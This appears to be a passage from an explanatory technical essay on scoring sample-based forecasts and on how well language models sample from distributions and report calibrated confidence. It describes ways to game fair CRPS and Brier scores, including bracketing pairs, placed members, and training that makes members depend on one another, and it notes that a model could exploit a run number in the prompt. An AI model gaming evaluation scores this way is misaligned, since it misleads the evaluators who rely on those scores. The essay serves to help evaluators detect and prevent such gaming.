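| Yes, yes | 6% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average for honest sampling | | 0.28 | 0.19 |

Always reporting "no" twice improves the expected plug-in score from 0.28 to 0.25. Always reporting one "yes" and one "no" improves the expected fair score from 0.19 to 0, the best possible.

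Random sampling can match the best fixed set only if every set it might produce has the same expected score. If that were true for every belief, the score could not depend on the forecast. Fair scores avoid this limit because they are meant to compare only forecasters who sample at random. Among those, the one who samples from the true distribution gets the best expected score.

### The best members under the plug-in CRPS

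A short calculation gives the best fixed set of M members for the plug-in CRPS. Suppose we sort the members from lowest to highest and raise the i-th by a small distance d that does not reach the next member. Let F be the forecaster's probability that the outcome lies below this member.

The member moves away from the outcome with probability F and towards it with probability 1 − F. The average distance to the outcome is therefore expected to change by (2F − 1)d/M. The member also moves away from the i − 1 members below it and towards the M − i members above it, which changes the credit for spread by (2i − M − 1)d/M². Subtracting the credit gives the change in the expected score:

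(2d/M) × (F − (i − ½)/M).

Raising the i-th member improves the score as long as F is below (i − ½)/M and worsens it after that. Its best place is therefore the quantile at level (i − ½)/M, a result Bröcker published in 2012. With ten members, the levels are 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. For the temperature forecast centred on 28 degrees, the best ten members are 23.0, 24.8, 25.9, 26.8, 27.6, 28.4, 29.2, 30.1, 31.2 and 33.0.

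The scoringrules manual gives a formula for the plug-in CRPS of M members as twice the average of M quantile scores, one for each sorted member, at these same levels. Choosing members for the plug-in CRPS is therefore the same task as choosing M quantiles to report for the quantile score.

The gain is large when there are few samples. The table gives expected plug-in scores when the outcome follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the forecaster knows this. Honest draws are independent draws from that curve.

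| Members | Honest draws | Placed at the best quantiles | Honest draws needed to match the placed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 27 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.57 | about 140 |

With ten members, placement improves the expected score by about 8% without any extra knowledge of the outcome.

Placement also explains why the plug-in CRPS encourages overconfidence in forecasters who sample at random. Fricker and colleagues prove that the best distribution to sample from is the forecaster's belief distribution with both tails cut off at levels 1/(2M) and 1 − 1/(2M), the levels of the outermost placed members. A forecaster with ten random members would score best by never drawing from the lowest or highest 5% of their belief distribution.

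### Placed members in weather forecasting

Meteorologists openly choose ensemble members deliberately instead of drawing them at random. Many correct the forecast for each location by fitting a probability distribution, then take a set of members from that distribution. *COBASE* (2025) finds that on real temperature forecasts, members taken at evenly spaced quantiles have a better average CRPS than random draws.

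Placing members instead of drawing them at random can also make scoring more accurate. *Estimation of the Continuous Ranked Probability Score with Limited Information* (Zamo and Naveau, 2017) tested how well sets of members estimate the CRPS of a bell curve for one fixed outcome, where the exact value is 0.2365. A single random set could still be off by 10% with several hundred members. The plug-in CRPS of placed members was far more accurate, even with fewer than ten members, and about as accurate as an average over 1,000 random sets. Ten placed members give 0.239, an error of about 1%.

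A comparison can favor one forecast if its members are chosen to improve the score while the other's are drawn at random. *Improving sub-seasonal wind-speed forecasts in Europe with a non-linear model* (2024) compares a new 200-member forecast with a ten-member forecast from the ECMWF. To make the sizes equal, it replaces the 200 members with ten of their quantiles, at the levels that minimize the CRPS, and leaves the ECMWF members unchanged. If both systems had the same information and their forecasts were bell curves, the new one would still appear about 8% better, so part of any advantage measured this way may come from how the members were chosen.

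The levels with the best CRPS also distort one kind of calibration. Ten honest draws leave eleven gaps, each with a 9.1% chance of containing the outcome. With ten members at levels from 5% to 95%, the chance is 5% for each of the two outer gaps and 10% for each of the nine inner gaps. *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling* (2013) warns that these levels fail to maintain calibration in some respects. *Spatial postprocessing of ensemble forecasts for temperature using nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression* (2014) instead uses levels of i/(M + 1), which make the gaps equally likely to contain the outcome. For ten members and a bell curve, this raises the expected plug-in CRPS only slightly, from 0.568 to 0.572.

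A forecast for many places must also specify which value at one weather station goes with which value at another. *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* chooses these combinations by minimizing a score. It takes 50 evenly spaced quantiles at each German station and starts from an arrangement based on past observations. It then picks a station at random, swaps two of its values, and keeps the swap if it improves a blend of the energy and variogram scores on the training days. When the method handled wind speed and temperature separately, its energy score on later days was 1% to 2% better than that of the strongest existing method, and its variogram score was 5% to 8% better.

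The gains persisted on days the program had not trained on, so they probably reflect real patterns in how weather varies across Germany. But different arrangements can have nearly the same average scores. A version that also penalized miscalibration represented the covariances between stations better, but sometimes improved the other scores less.

### Bracketing the outcome under a fair score

The fair CRPS gives more credit for spread, because it divides by M(M − 1) instead of M². Repeating the calculation with this change, the expected score changes by

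(2d/M) × (F − (i − 1)/(M − 1))

when the i-th member rises by d. The best levels are now (i − 1)/(M − 1), which run from 0% for the lowest member to 100% for the highest. With three members, the best set is the median and the two ends of the range. If the range has no ends, as with a bell curve, moving the outer members further out always improves the expected score, though by less and less.

A forecaster with two members can improve the fair CRPS by placing one far below the likely temperatures and the other far above them. Suppose the members are −50 and 60 degrees, and tomorrow's highest temperature is 29. The members are 79 and 31 degrees from the outcome, an average of 55. They are 110 degrees apart, and half of that is also 55, so subtracting gives a fair CRPS of 0. Any pair with the outcome between them also scores 0. Honest draws from the bell curve centred on 28 degrees have a worse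 expected score of 1.7.

If the outcome falls outside the pair, the score is its distance from the nearer number. The interval score penalizes both width and misses, but the two-member fair CRPS doesn't penalize width. A forecaster can therefore get a perfect score every day by giving two numbers far enough apart to contain the outcome in any city on Earth.

The exploit weakens as the number of samples grows. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, honestly drawn samples have an expected fair CRPS of 0.56, regardless of how many there are.

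| Members | Lowest expected fair CRPS with chosen members |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.55 |

The "almost fair" CRPS that some developers use in training can still be improved by spreading the samples widely. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* explains that it is meant to constrain a member that the fair score leaves free when all the other members equal the outcome. Blending in some of the plug-in score adds only a small penalty for width. With 95% of the weight on the fair score, a pair at 15 and 41 degrees scores 0.33 if the temperature lands between them, while two honest draws have an expected score of 1.76.

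For yes-or-no questions, the matching trick is to give one "yes" and one "no". Ferro shows that a fair score can't penalize a single wrong member, and a mixed pair always has exactly one. Under every fair score for two members, the pair therefore scores the same as two correct members, whether or not the event happens. This is true whether the event's probability is 1% or 99%.

With four members and a belief of 25%, the best choice under the fair Brier score is exactly one "yes". Its expected score is 0.125, compared with 0.19 for honest draws. In larger sets, a forecaster would include one "yes" for every event that is possible at all, because a single wrong "yes" is not penalized. The plug-in Brier score instead rewards leaving out very unlikely events.

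Language models can produce such sets without any attempt to game the score. If a model lists 1859 and 1869 as possible opening years for the Suez Canal in one reply, exactly one is right, so the list gets the maximum two-sample Brier estimate of 1. Independent draws from a model that puts 70% on 1869 would score 0.82 on average.

### When training makes members depend on one another

Roberts shows that this can happen in training, without anyone choosing members by hand, when a correction to a weather forecast adjusts each member using information from the whole set.

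The simplest case is the correction from the previous section, which adjusts the average of the members and scales each member's distance from it. In Roberts's example, the original forecasts are already reliable, and each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and random noise, both with a standard deviation of 1. Roberts chooses the correction that minimizes the expected fair CRPS. The spread–error ratio in the table compares the spread of the members with the typical error of their average, adjusting for the number of members. It is 1 for a reliable forecast.

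| Members | Fair CRPS of honest draws | Fair CRPS after the "best" correction | Spread–error ratio after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.564 | 0.446 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 0.564 | 0.556 | 1.24 |
| 50 | 0.564 | 0.564 | 1.04 |

With three members, the correction appears to improve the forecast by 21%, but it makes the spread almost two and a half times what it should be. The plug-in CRPS is worse for the corrected members (0.89) than for honest draws (0.75).

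The corrected members do well because, like the bracketing pair, they tend to lie on both sides of the outcome. Their differences from their shared average add up to zero, so if one member lies above it, the others must on balance lie below. Multiplying these differences by 2.4 moves the members further apart on opposite sides of the average. Roberts's formulas imply that, for a given predictable part, any two of the three corrected members have a correlation of −0.43, close to −0.5, the lowest correlation that all three pairs can share.

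The fair CRPS uses the average distance between members to estimate the average distance between independent draws. If dependence makes the members farther apart on average than independent draws would be, the fair score falls by half the difference. The plug-in CRPS falls by (M − 1)/(2M) of the difference, which is a third with three members. So the fair score can be more misleading than the plug-in score when a set is small and its members are dependent. But the plug-in score doesn't solve this either, because minimizing it in the same example gives members with only 69% of the variance of the outcomes with three members and 90% with ten.

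#### The weather test

Roberts then tested a neural network on ECMWF forecasts of weekly average temperature up to six weeks ahead. The network, called an ensemble transformer, adjusts each member after comparing it with the others. Roberts trained it on forecasts for 1959 to 2017 to minimize the fair CRPS, once with nine members and once with three.

With nine members, the fair CRPS fell, but the spread was about 20% larger than the error. With three members, the fair CRPS was much lower still, but the forecasts were useless. The spread–error ratio was 2.8, and both spread and error reached ten times their values in the uncorrected forecasts. The problem persisted on years that Roberts had kept out of training, so an ordinary test on new data would not have revealed it.

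Changing the number of members did reveal it. Roberts applied the network trained on nine members to sets of nine and of 100, and scored departures from the normal temperature for the time of year. The network seemed to improve the forecasts for weeks two to six considerably with nine members, but with 100 it seemed to make them worse than no correction.

Roberts's remedy is a trajectory transformer, which has nearly the same design but stops the members from exchanging information. It processes each member separately and compares the different weeks within that member's forecast. Training with three or nine members gave nearly the same results, as did testing with nine or 100, and the spread matched the error. The drawback is that the network has to learn indirectly how to correct the average and the spread, because it doesn't process the whole set together. Most of its benefit came from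 removing constant biases. Once Roberts discounted those, the gains were limited and the first week was slightly worse than before. Roberts presents the network as a proof of concept, not as a replacement for current methods.

Another remedy is to train on large sets, which works if the dependence fades as members are added, as it does in the simple example. Developers could also add a penalty for unreliable forecasts to the training objective.

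### Correcting a score for known dependence

A score can allow for dependence if the evaluator knows its form. Ferro gives an example for yes-or-no events in which every pair of members has the same correlation c. If k of the M members say "yes" and y is the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, the fair score is

(k/M − y)² − (1 + cM/(1 − c)) × k(M − k)/(M²(M − 1)).

With a correlation of zero, this is the fair Brier score. With four members and a correlation of 0.2, the correction doubles, because similar members disagree less than independent ones would. Negative correlation reduces the correction. A pair that always has one "yes" and one "no" has a correlation of −1, which removes the correction, so the pair scores 0.25, the same as a stated probability of 50%.

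Some kinds of dependence rule out any useful fair score. Suppose each of two members is "yes" with probability p, and both are "yes" with probability p^c, where c is now a fixed power greater than 1. If c is 2, the members are independent. For any other value, Ferro proves that a score is fair only if it doesn't depend on the forecast, because the condition for honesty contains powers of p that otherwise can't cancel for every belief.

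An evaluator therefore must know how the members depend on one another before choosing a score. Forecasters often know that their members are dependent but can't supply a formula for the dependence. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on Google DeepMind's AI weather model, rejects the fair CRPS for this reason. The model starts each forecast from one of a limited number of estimates of the current weather, so a larger set must reuse them. The European wind study has a similar problem because it creates its 200 members by varying a smaller set of forecasts. Both use the plug-in CRPS instead, which at least measures the set that users receive.

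### What the evaluator has to enforce

No score can create an incentive for independence, so the evaluator has to ensure it when collecting the members. A language model should answer the same prompt in separate conversations, without access to earlier answers. The prompt shouldn't include a run number, because a model could use it to give a low value in the first run and a high one in the second. The evaluator also has to keep every answer. If a developer runs a model 100 times and submits only the ten most evenly spaced answers, those ten are placed members, even though each came from a separate run.

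Whether quantile placement is cheating depends on what the forecaster says the members are. Fricker and colleagues explain that a sample set can be read as the only outcomes the forecaster considers possible, as a list of specific features of the forecaster's belief, such as quantiles, or as a random sample. They think forecasters most often intend a random sample, but note that CMIP5, a large public archive of climate predictions, includes no statement of which reading is right. A forecaster who reports ten values and labels them as the 5% to 95% quantiles has not misled anyone, and the plug-in CRPS is a suitable score for those values.

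For a single quantity, ten values placed at the 5th, 15th, 25th and so on up to the 95th percentile of the forecaster's distribution are often more useful than ten random draws. The share of placed values above any threshold is within 5 percentage points of the forecaster's probability of exceeding it. With ten random draws, the typical error for an event with a probability of 25% is about 14 points.

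The same values mislead a reader who takes them for random draws. In the temperature example, where there is a 1% chance of more than 35 degrees, about 10% of sets of ten random draws would include such a temperature, but the placed set never does. Pooled over many days, the placed members also have a standard deviation that is 6% too small. Someone using them to simulate a year of electricity demand would underestimate both ordinary variation and extremes.

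Bracketing under the fair CRPS is harder to defend. A pair at −50 and 60 degrees could accurately be labelled "lowest and highest conceivable temperature", but its perfect score still wouldn't measure the forecaster's skill. An evaluator who can't verify that members are independent should therefore ask for quantiles at stated levels and use the quantile score. The forecaster then has no reason to pass off chosen values as random samples, and the reader knows what each number means.

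## Can language models draw samples from a distribution they can describe?

Separate conversations keep a language model's answers from influencing one another, but the answers form a useful sample only if the model gives each one at the right rate. A researcher can test this by sending the same prompt in 200 fresh conversations, telling the model to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. A model that sampled correctly would answer A about 140 times.

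The scores in earlier sections compare a forecast with one outcome. Here the researcher knows the whole target distribution and can compare it directly with the answers, usually by total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P is the distribution of the collected answers, Q is the target, and the sum is over every possible answer x. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under P and Q.

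If a model always answers A, its distance from the 70/30 target is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. If the target gives five answers 20% each, a model that always gives the same answer is at a distance of 0.8. A distance of 0.3 can therefore mean complete failure on a lopsided target. Even a model that samples correctly will usually be some distance from the target by chance. With 200 calls, that distance averages about 0.03 for the 70/30 target and 0.06 for the five equal answers.

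### One answer, 200 times

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) ran this test on OpenAI's GPT-4o at a temperature of 1, with 200 calls for each target.

| Target in the prompt | Answers | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 5 every time | 0 |
| A 70%, B 30% | A every time | 0.30 |
| A 30%, B 70% | B every time | 0.30 |
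| Three answers at 50%, 30%, 20% | The likeliest one 98% of the time | 0.48 |
| 1 or 5 at 50% each, never 2, 3 or 4 | 1 every time | 0.50 |
| 1 to 5 at 20% each | One number 94% of the time | 0.74 |

The model responded to the instructions, changing its answer from A to B when the probabilities were reversed and never giving the forbidden numbers 2, 3 and 4. But it used each distribution to pick one answer instead of sampling from it.

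A higher temperature can't fix this. The network gives every possible token a score called a logit. If two logits differ by g, the software picks the higher-scoring token e^(g/T) times as often as the other at temperature T. For the 70/30 target the gap was 14.75, which made A about 2.5 million times as likely as B at a temperature of 1. At 2, the highest value that OpenAI's interface accepted, B would still appear only about once in 1,600 answers. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17. The top two of the three answers would need a temperature of about 7 to reach their 50/30 ratio, and no finite temperature produces an even split between 1 and 5 if their logits differ. Without the instruction to sample, the gap between A and B was only 6.5, so asking for a distribution concentrated more of the probability on one answer.

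GPT-4o also failed when Jang and colleagues asked it for a random value. It gave 42 in 78% of calls for a whole number from 1 to 100, 7 in 97% of calls for a number from 1 to 10, and heads in 85% of coin flips. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls.

Giving a language model a sampling procedure does not necessarily make it sample correctly. To answer A 70% of the time, for example, the model would write down a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if the number is below 0.7. GPT-4o's numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so the procedure always led to A. With five equally likely answers, the final answer also matched the model's own random number only 37.5% of the time.

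### The effect of post-training

Developers train a base language model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and give good answers. Jang and colleagues compared models before and after this post-training on five targets: a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, and three distributions over five answers. The average distance from the target would be about 0.04 for 200 correct draws and 0.54 for always giving the likeliest answer.

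| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models did not sample reliably, and all three did badly on the two uneven distributions over five answers. But instruction tuning made the average worse in every family, leaving Qwen with the same average as a model that never varies its answer.

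The developers of OLMo-2 released a copy of the model after each stage of training, so Jang and colleagues could measure the change between stages. The average distance rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

More training does not always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder starts from the same base model as the instruction-tuned Qwen and adds ordinary pretraining on trillions more tokens. Its average distance was 0.17.

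The base models' prompts included three worked examples and the tuned models' prompts included none, which weakens the comparison between them. Jang and colleagues therefore ran another test with the same prompt throughout. They took the difference between the tuned and base networks' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and added different amounts of it to the base network. Sampling generally got worse as they added more, and at 125% of the difference it was worse than in the released model.

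Token probabilities show the same pattern. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked two versions of OLMo-3 for a random digit. The base model gave every digit a probability between 6% and 14%, while the version trained to reason gave 69% to the digit 3.

The evidence from *UnpredictaBench*, a set of 448 sampling tasks, is less clear. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) write that instruction tuning slightly improved three small models, but several of their reported scores suggest the opposite.

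One likely cause is that much of post-training grades answers one at a time, which rewards a model for always giving the most probable answer. The OLMo-2 results fit this explanation but can't prove it, because each training stage builds on the last and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of any one stage. Jang and colleagues suggest rewarding groups of answers instead, as a later section explains.

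### Describing a distribution and listing its members

Jang and colleagues then tried ten prompts on GPT-4o with the same five targets, eight for getting one draw per call and two for getting a description of the whole distribution in one reply.

| Prompt | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Plain request for one draw | 0.52 |
| Report of the model's past answers and how far off they were | 0.47 |
| Apology for unclear earlier instructions | 0.48 |
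| The same report, worded as being about "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| Explicit warning against repeating one answer | 0.52 |
| Twenty example draws | 0.50 |
| Silent step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
| Written sampling procedure | 0.48 |
| List of 20 draws in one reply | 0.03 |
| Stated probability for each answer | 0.03 |

These prompts include the target distribution, so a model can state the probabilities by copying them. The contrast therefore shows that GPT-4o can repeat an instruction that it can't carry out across separate calls, but not that it can describe a real-world distribution without being given the probabilities. The survey experiments below are a better test of that.

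The list of 20 is closer to a description than to a random sample. GPT-4o listed the members in nearly the same order in all ten separate replies, and its coin flips tended to alternate between heads and tails. For five equally likely answers, the 200 listed members matched the target exactly, whereas 200 random draws would miss it by about 0.06. The model was fitting its list to the distribution, much as a forecaster does by placing members at evenly spaced quantiles. When Jang and colleagues asked for a list of one, the model went back to favouring a single answer.

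Models do less well when asked for long lists of values from more complicated distributions. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models for 1,000 values from each of 15 distributions, including bell curves and several with heavy tails. They then tested statistically whether the values could plausibly have come from the target distribution. When a model gave all 1,000 values in one reply, the best model passed on 40% of the distributions and the median model on 7%. When each value came from a separate call, ten of the 11 models passed on none.

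The order of values in a list can also be predictable. In Gu and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes repeated the same sequence of digits every ten values. The overall frequencies were about right, but anyone who noticed the pattern could predict the next digit.

### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents. They describe a person in the prompt, ask the model to answer as that person, and pool the answers from many personas to estimate public opinion. The true distribution of answers comes from a real survey and does not appear in the prompt, so the model needs knowledge of public opinion to describe that distribution well.

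Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, had already found that models describe opinions better than they simulate them. They asked five models how groups such as Democrats or women would answer questions about politics, culture and books, and obtained each distribution in three ways:

- the token probabilities of the answer options;
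- a list of 30 simulated answers in one reply;
- a stated percentage for each option.

The table gives the average total variation distance from the real groups' answers.

| Model | Stated percentages | List of 30 | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
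| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every option the same probability would give a distance of 0.363, which is better than any of the token probabilities in the table. Separate calls draw from these token probabilities, so they would do just as badly. Adjusting the temperature lowered the distance for GPT-4 from 0.550 to 0.273 but barely helped Llama, whose distance was 0.469 afterwards.

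Part of the gap between lists and stated percentages may be unavoidable, because 30 answers can only approximate a distribution. Even 30 random draws from the true distribution would have an average distance of 0.115 from it. The lists were still much closer to the true distribution than the token probabilities were, so a list of 30 answers is weak evidence of how a model behaves over 30 separate calls.

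Jang and colleagues tested the separate calls that survey simulations use. For each of 100 Pew Research Center survey questions with five-point answer scales, they called GPT-4o once for each of 100 personas, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The pooled answers had an average distance of 0.46 from the real ones. When they instead asked GPT-4o once per question, without personas, for the percentage choosing each answer, the average distance was 0.22.

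Each persona's answers varied little. The researchers repeated 100 combinations of persona and question 50 times each, and 57 of the combinations produced the same answer every time. This is a problem when people with the same six characteristics disagree. If 60% of them support a policy and 40% oppose it, a model that always gives the majority view reports 100% support. Pooling many personas then exaggerates whichever view most groups lean towards.

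Choosing personas to match the people who answered each question didn't help: the distance was 0.48. Sampling also wasn't a good fallback where the model's knowledge was poor. On the 25 questions with the worst descriptions, the average distance was 0.34 for descriptions and 0.49 for pooled personas.

Someone who needs an individual answer from each persona, for example to simulate a conversation, can't use a description of the distribution. For this case, Jang and colleagues propose randomly varying the order of the options, the wording of the question and the persona's position in the prompt on each call. This reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36 with no extra calls. Changing only the spacing, punctuation and opening words had little effect.

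The correlation between the simulated and real differences between Democrats and Republicans also rose, from 0.57 to 0.68, which suggests that some of the added variety reflects real opinion. The overall improvement alone could have been noise, because almost any added variety would bring a collapsed set of answers closer to a real survey. A distance of 0.36 is still large. On the different set of questions used by Meister and colleagues, assigning equal probability to every answer did about as well.

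Descriptions also depend on a model's knowledge of the population. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) asked models to state, in percentages, how people would answer the World Values Survey. The percentages from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 against answers from the United States and 0.79 against those from Egypt, where 1 is a perfect match.

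### Newer models, reasoning and tools

Jang and colleagues repeated their tests on five other models. The table shows each model's average distance from the five targets and the number it gave most often when asked for a random number from 1 to 100.

| Model | Favourite number | Share of calls | Separate calls | Lists of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 0.29 | 0.00 |
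| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 0.39 | 0.00 |

Language models have not steadily improved at sampling. GPT-5.4 varied its answers far more than GPT-4o, but it passed only 15% of the tasks in *UnpredictaBench*, compared with 24% for GPT-4o. The benchmark calls a model 100 times per task and applies a lenient statistical test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 5% of the tasks, and the best model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, passed 33%. An ordinary random number generator passed all of them.

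Reasoning before answering helps only a little. When Abaskohi and colleagues turned on reasoning for four models, the share of tasks passed rose by between 0 and 3.5 percentage points. Asking Nemotron for ten values per reply raised its share by 17 points.

Gu and colleagues show how a predictable model could cause harm. They told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one per call, each with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't guess which. Over 1,024 calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C 70% of the time and server D 0.1% of the time. An attacker who noticed this could target D and succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% against uniformly random inspections. Gemini 3.5 Flash was equally easy to exploit.

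Access to a random number generator solved the problem only with careful instructions. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models run Python code, the models called a random number function but kept getting the same results. Such functions compute their output from a starting number called a seed, and the system probably reset the seed for every call. Telling the model to take the seed from the current time fixed this for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 models sometimes left out that line of code. Even with time-based seeds, calls made at almost the same moment could favour certain numbers.

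A more reliable method is to put a fresh random number in each prompt, so the model only has to convert that number into a sample. Given 0.639 and seven colours, for example, it can divide the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts and pick the colour whose part contains 0.639. In the Qwen3 family, models with at least 4 billion parameters did this well enough to pass a statistical test for random digits, and those with at least 8 billion also passed a test for draws from a bell curve.

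All of these tests predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so they don't show whether the newest models have the same weakness.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by asking the model for its probabilities and using ordinary software to make any random draws. If the evaluator only needs to score the forecast, the stated probabilities are enough and can be scored directly.

### Following a distribution and expressing uncertainty

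These experiments mostly test whether a model can follow a distribution someone else specified, which is a different skill from expressing its own uncertainty. To follow a 70/30 instruction, a model must turn numbers in the prompt into matching token probabilities. When a user asks what year the Suez Canal opened, the model only has to answer, and any variation between runs comes from token sampling. A model that can't simulate a coin flip may still answer 1869 in 70% of runs.

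Those answers are by definition correct draws from the model's own answer distribution, because that distribution is how often the model gives each answer. Their frequencies may still be a poor guide to how likely each answer is to be right, which the next section examines.

For this kind of uncertainty, describing can be harder than sampling. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from language models to each of many factual questions, then asked the same models to summarise all the answers they might give. They scored each summary on how closely it matched the 50 answers in helping another model fill in missing words, with lower scores being better. Qwen2.5 72B's summaries scored 94 when written directly and 96 after reasoning, both worse than the 91 for giving only its top answer. The score improved to 84 when the model summarised 20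 of its own sampled answers.

For 36% of the questions, the summaries written after reasoning listed several possible answers although the model's sampled answers all agreed. Without sampling first, models trained specifically to reason were no better at summarising their own answers.

A yes-or-no forecast requires both skills, because the model has to estimate a probability and then answer "yes" at that rate across repeated calls. If a model would state a 70% chance of rain but answers "yes" in every call, its samples imply a 100% chance. The survey results are the closest evidence, since the model had to work out the distribution itself.

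## Are repeated answers or stated confidence better calibrated?

Neither repeated answers nor stated confidence is better calibrated for every model. How often a language model repeats an answer to a factual question and how much confidence it states in that answer are both possible measures of how likely the answer is to be right. Answer frequencies are well calibrated in many base models, but instruction tuning and written reasoning often worsen their calibration. Stated confidence is poorly calibrated in many small models and surprisingly well calibrated in some recent ones.

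### How to obtain each number

An evaluator who counts answers has to treat those that differ only in wording as the same. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, do this in four steps:

1. They put five example questions and answers in the prompt and collect 50 replies to the same question at a temperature of 1.
2. A second language model reduces each reply to a short standard answer and groups those that mean the same. For some maths problems, a simple program extracts the final answer instead.
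3. The largest group becomes the model's answer, and its share of the 50 replies becomes the confidence.
4. They compare that answer with the correct one and repeat the procedure over many questions. If the model is calibrated, about 70% of the answers with a 70% share are right.

The confidence comes out too low if the second model splits one meaning into two groups, and too high if it merges two meanings into one.

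An evaluator can get stated confidence from a single run by asking the model for an answer and a confidence number from 0 to 100. In a self-check, the evaluator shows the model its own answer in a separate call and asks how likely it is to be right. With several runs, the evaluator can average the confidence numbers from the runs that gave the most common answer.

Token probability is easiest to use on multiple-choice questions. The evaluator takes the network's probabilities for the tokens A, B, C and D and divides each by their sum. For free-text answers, researchers often average the probabilities of all the answer's tokens, but this average partly measures how predictable the wording is.

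### This answer or a fresh one

Take again the model that dates the Suez Canal to 1869 in 70% of runs and to 1859 in the other 30%. Someone who has received a reply wants to know whether that reply is right, so the ideal confidence is 100% for "1869" and 0% for "1859". Someone deciding whether to ask the model at all wants to know the chance that a new answer would be right, which is 70%. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call the first target response calibration and the second capability calibration.

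Let μ be the chance that a fresh answer is right and s the confidence reported before seeing any answer. If an evaluator scores s against one random answer, the expected Brier score has the same two parts as for any other event:

(s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ).

In the example, the second term is 0.21 even for a perfect confidence of 70%. To measure the first term alone, the evaluator needs an estimate of μ, such as μ̂, the share of right answers in k runs.

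With few runs, this estimate makes the confidence look worse than it is. The share μ̂ varies by chance with variance μ(1 − μ)/k, which adds the same amount to the expected value of (s − μ̂)². With five runs, a perfect confidence of 70% appears to have an error of 0.042. The corrected error is

(s − μ̂)² − μ̂(1 − μ̂)/(k − 1).

The divisor is k − 1 because μ̂(1 − μ̂) is slightly too small on average. The same correction turns the plug-in Brier score into the fair one. It needs at least two runs, and s must not come from the same runs as μ̂. Yang and colleagues use 100 runs per question, which keeps the excess at or below 0.0025 without a correction.

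The share of runs that give the most common answer equals μ, the chance that a new run is correct, only if that answer is correct. If a model answered 1859 in 70% of runs and the correct year was different, the share would be 70%, but μ would be at most 30%.

Yang and colleagues also asked three models how likely they were to answer each question correctly, without showing them an answer. The mean squared error for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, was 0.12 on TriviaQA's trivia questions and 0.02 on a set of competition maths problems. Qwen3-8B had errors of 0.25 and 0.10 on the same two sets. Its error on SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, was 0.47, worse than the 0.31 expected from picking a confidence at random.

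### What training does to answer frequencies

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions and two of maths problems. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated over meanings, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

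Nakkiran and colleagues start their explanation from the logarithmic score, which pretraining minimizes. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to one meaning but is right in only 60% of such cases. Lowering the probability of every text with that meaning would improve its score. They prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. They then assume, without a full proof, that pretraining finds the improvements that are easy to learn.

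Such an adjustment is easy only if the model can predict, before writing its first word, how likely its answer is to have each possible meaning. To test this, the researchers trained small add-ons for Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's answers from the question alone. The models whose add-ons predicted this distribution well were also better calibrated.

Step-by-step reasoning breaks the condition, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. Base models that wrote out their reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, were underconfident. The most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of the answers. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on harder problems.

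Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident in their answer frequencies even without written reasoning. A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B suggests that training on pairs of better and worse answers is responsible. The version given this further training was less well calibrated than the base model and a version tuned on example answers, both trained with the logarithmic score. Post-training also makes models worse at sampling from a given distribution, as the previous section described, and a loss of variety could explain both results.

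### Comparisons on factual questions

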